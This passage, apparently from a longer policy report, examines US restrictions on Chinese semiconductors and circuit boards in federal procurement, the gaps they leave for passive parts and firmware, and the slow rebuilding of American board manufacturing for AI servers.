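Another law, Section 5949 of the defense act for 2023, restricts federal purchases that include certain Chinese semiconductors. It applies to all executive agencies, not just the Defense Department, and takes effect on December 23, 2027. The proposed rule is in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). The law covers three Chinese chipmakers, SMIC, ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies, and their affiliates. Unlike the circuit board ban, which depends mainly on where the board was made, this restriction depends mainly on who supplied the chip.

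The chip rule also requires much weaker proof. A contractor must make a reasonable inquiry into where its chips came from, but it doesn't need an independent audit. If it can't confirm that a product is free of banned chips, it may rely on its suppliers' certifications, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips Unpacking Proposed Section 5949 Supply Chain Ban*. Redstone adds that contractors would have to report a banned chip within 72 hours of finding it. These rules may work well for an honest company that has lost track of its parts, but a supplier that hides a malicious chip can also sign a false certificate.

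Neither law appears to restrict ordinary passive components or connectors. Resistors, capacitors and simple connectors contain no semiconductors, so the chip rule does not apply to them. The board ban covers boards with parts on them, but the department intends to check where the bare board came from. A contractor could therefore buy a board from Taiwan, fit it with capacitors and connectors from China, and use it in a weapon. The traceability records might show where the parts came from but give the department no grounds to reject them.

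| Part made in China | Board ban, in a sensitive military system | Federal chip limits |
|---|---|---|
| Server main board | Yes | Only if it carries a banned chip |
| Capacitor or simple connector | Apparently not | No |
| Power module | Probably, for its circuit board | Only if it contains a banned chip |
| Firmware by a Chinese contractor | No | No, if that is the only Chinese link |

A power module with a circuit board from Thailand and an American controller chip would therefore comply with both laws, even if a contractor in Shenzhen wrote its firmware.

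A third restriction has barred the Defense Department since June 30, 2026, from contracting directly with companies on its list of Chinese military companies, according to DLA Piper's *FAR proposed rule would prohibit certain semiconductor products and services* (2026). Because it depends on the company's identity, it would apply to a listed company's plant in any country, but it does little to restrict boards made by unlisted companies.

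### Building more boards in the United States

American plants already make boards for the military, so replacing Chinese boards in a few weapons programs is manageable, but replacing them in AI servers would be far harder. The board makers' association counts fewer than 145 circuit board companies in the United States now, down from more than 2,000 in 2000. The remaining companies depend heavily on military work, which usually involves small orders and strict specifications. A factory making boards for AI servers needs enough large orders to keep expensive machines busy.

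TTM's newest American plant shows how long expansion can take. The company announced the Syracuse, New York, plant in 2023, opened it in June 2026 and expects it to reach full output in 2028. The plant will make very dense boards, mainly for radar and missile defense. The project cost $130 million, including $30 million from the Defense Department. TTM already had the technology, experienced engineers and defense customers, so a new company would probably take longer.

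A plant started today on the same schedule would not reach full output until about 2031. By then, Nvidia will probably have replaced Vera Rubin several times. The owner would have to invest before knowing exactly what boards its customers will need, while Chinese fabricators continue to improve. Victory Giant said in its 2026 half-year report that it had mastered the main processes for a 36-layer board with 14 added layers on each side, well beyond the 24-layer boards it already mass-produces.

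Sanmina is the other public company that still makes circuit boards in the United States. It also assembles servers, so in principle it could make a board and build the rack around it domestically. But neither Sanmina nor TTM appears to have published how many AI server boards its American plants could produce, and a server maker cannot judge from capacity for military boards how quickly it could get tens of thousands of identical main boards a month. Buyers already face long waits for boards from any country.

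A bill in Congress is meant to make American boards more competitive by giving buyers a 25% tax credit on American-made boards and chip substrates. The House version would also add a $3 billion support program for manufacturers. Whiteside, who chairs the American board makers' association, has lobbied for the House version, H.R. 3597 (the PCBS Act). If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

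The credit would cover the price difference if an American board cost up to one-third more than a foreign one. If a foreign board cost $3,000 and an American one cost $4,000, the credit would be worth $1,000, so the buyer would pay the same for either. If the American board cost $6,000, the buyer would still pay $4,500 after the credit, 50% more than for the foreign board.

Chinese companies could also respond by cutting prices. WUS, which makes boards for AI servers and network switches, reported a gross margin of 40.5% on circuit boards in the first half of 2026. Gross margin leaves out costs such as research and administration, but one that large gives a company room to lower its prices if it fears losing a customer. The $3 billion program would help American manufacturers build factories, and could pay for about 23 plants that cost as much as TTM's in Syracuse. But companies committed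 more than three times as much to new circuit board capacity in China in 2026 alone.

The credit would apply to commercial buyers, so unlike the defense ban, it could change where the boards in AI servers come from. It would not directly pay anyone to inspect the boards. A new American fabricator would have the same access to inner wiring as a Chinese one, although Chinese officials would find it much harder to put pressure on its staff.

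China's government often accuses the United States of using national security as an excuse to restrict trade, and it has a large export industry to protect. 王, who is not arguing on the government's behalf, makes a more detailed economic argument. Chinese fabricators work close to their material suppliers and large customers, and they improve their methods with each new product. In this view, an American law can determine who gets military orders, but it can't create the same network of companies. The argument is persuasive about cost and speed, but it does not address whether someone in that network could tamper with a board.

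TTM's investments support the economic argument. In March 2026, while the company was preparing to open the Syracuse plant, part of its expansion site in China was still an empty building. By May it had installed drilling machines there, and its directors later approved further spending. TTM's data center and networking revenue had risen 91% in a year and accounted for 40% of its sales. The defense ban does not prevent TTM from selling boards from the Chinese site to companies that build commercial AI servers.
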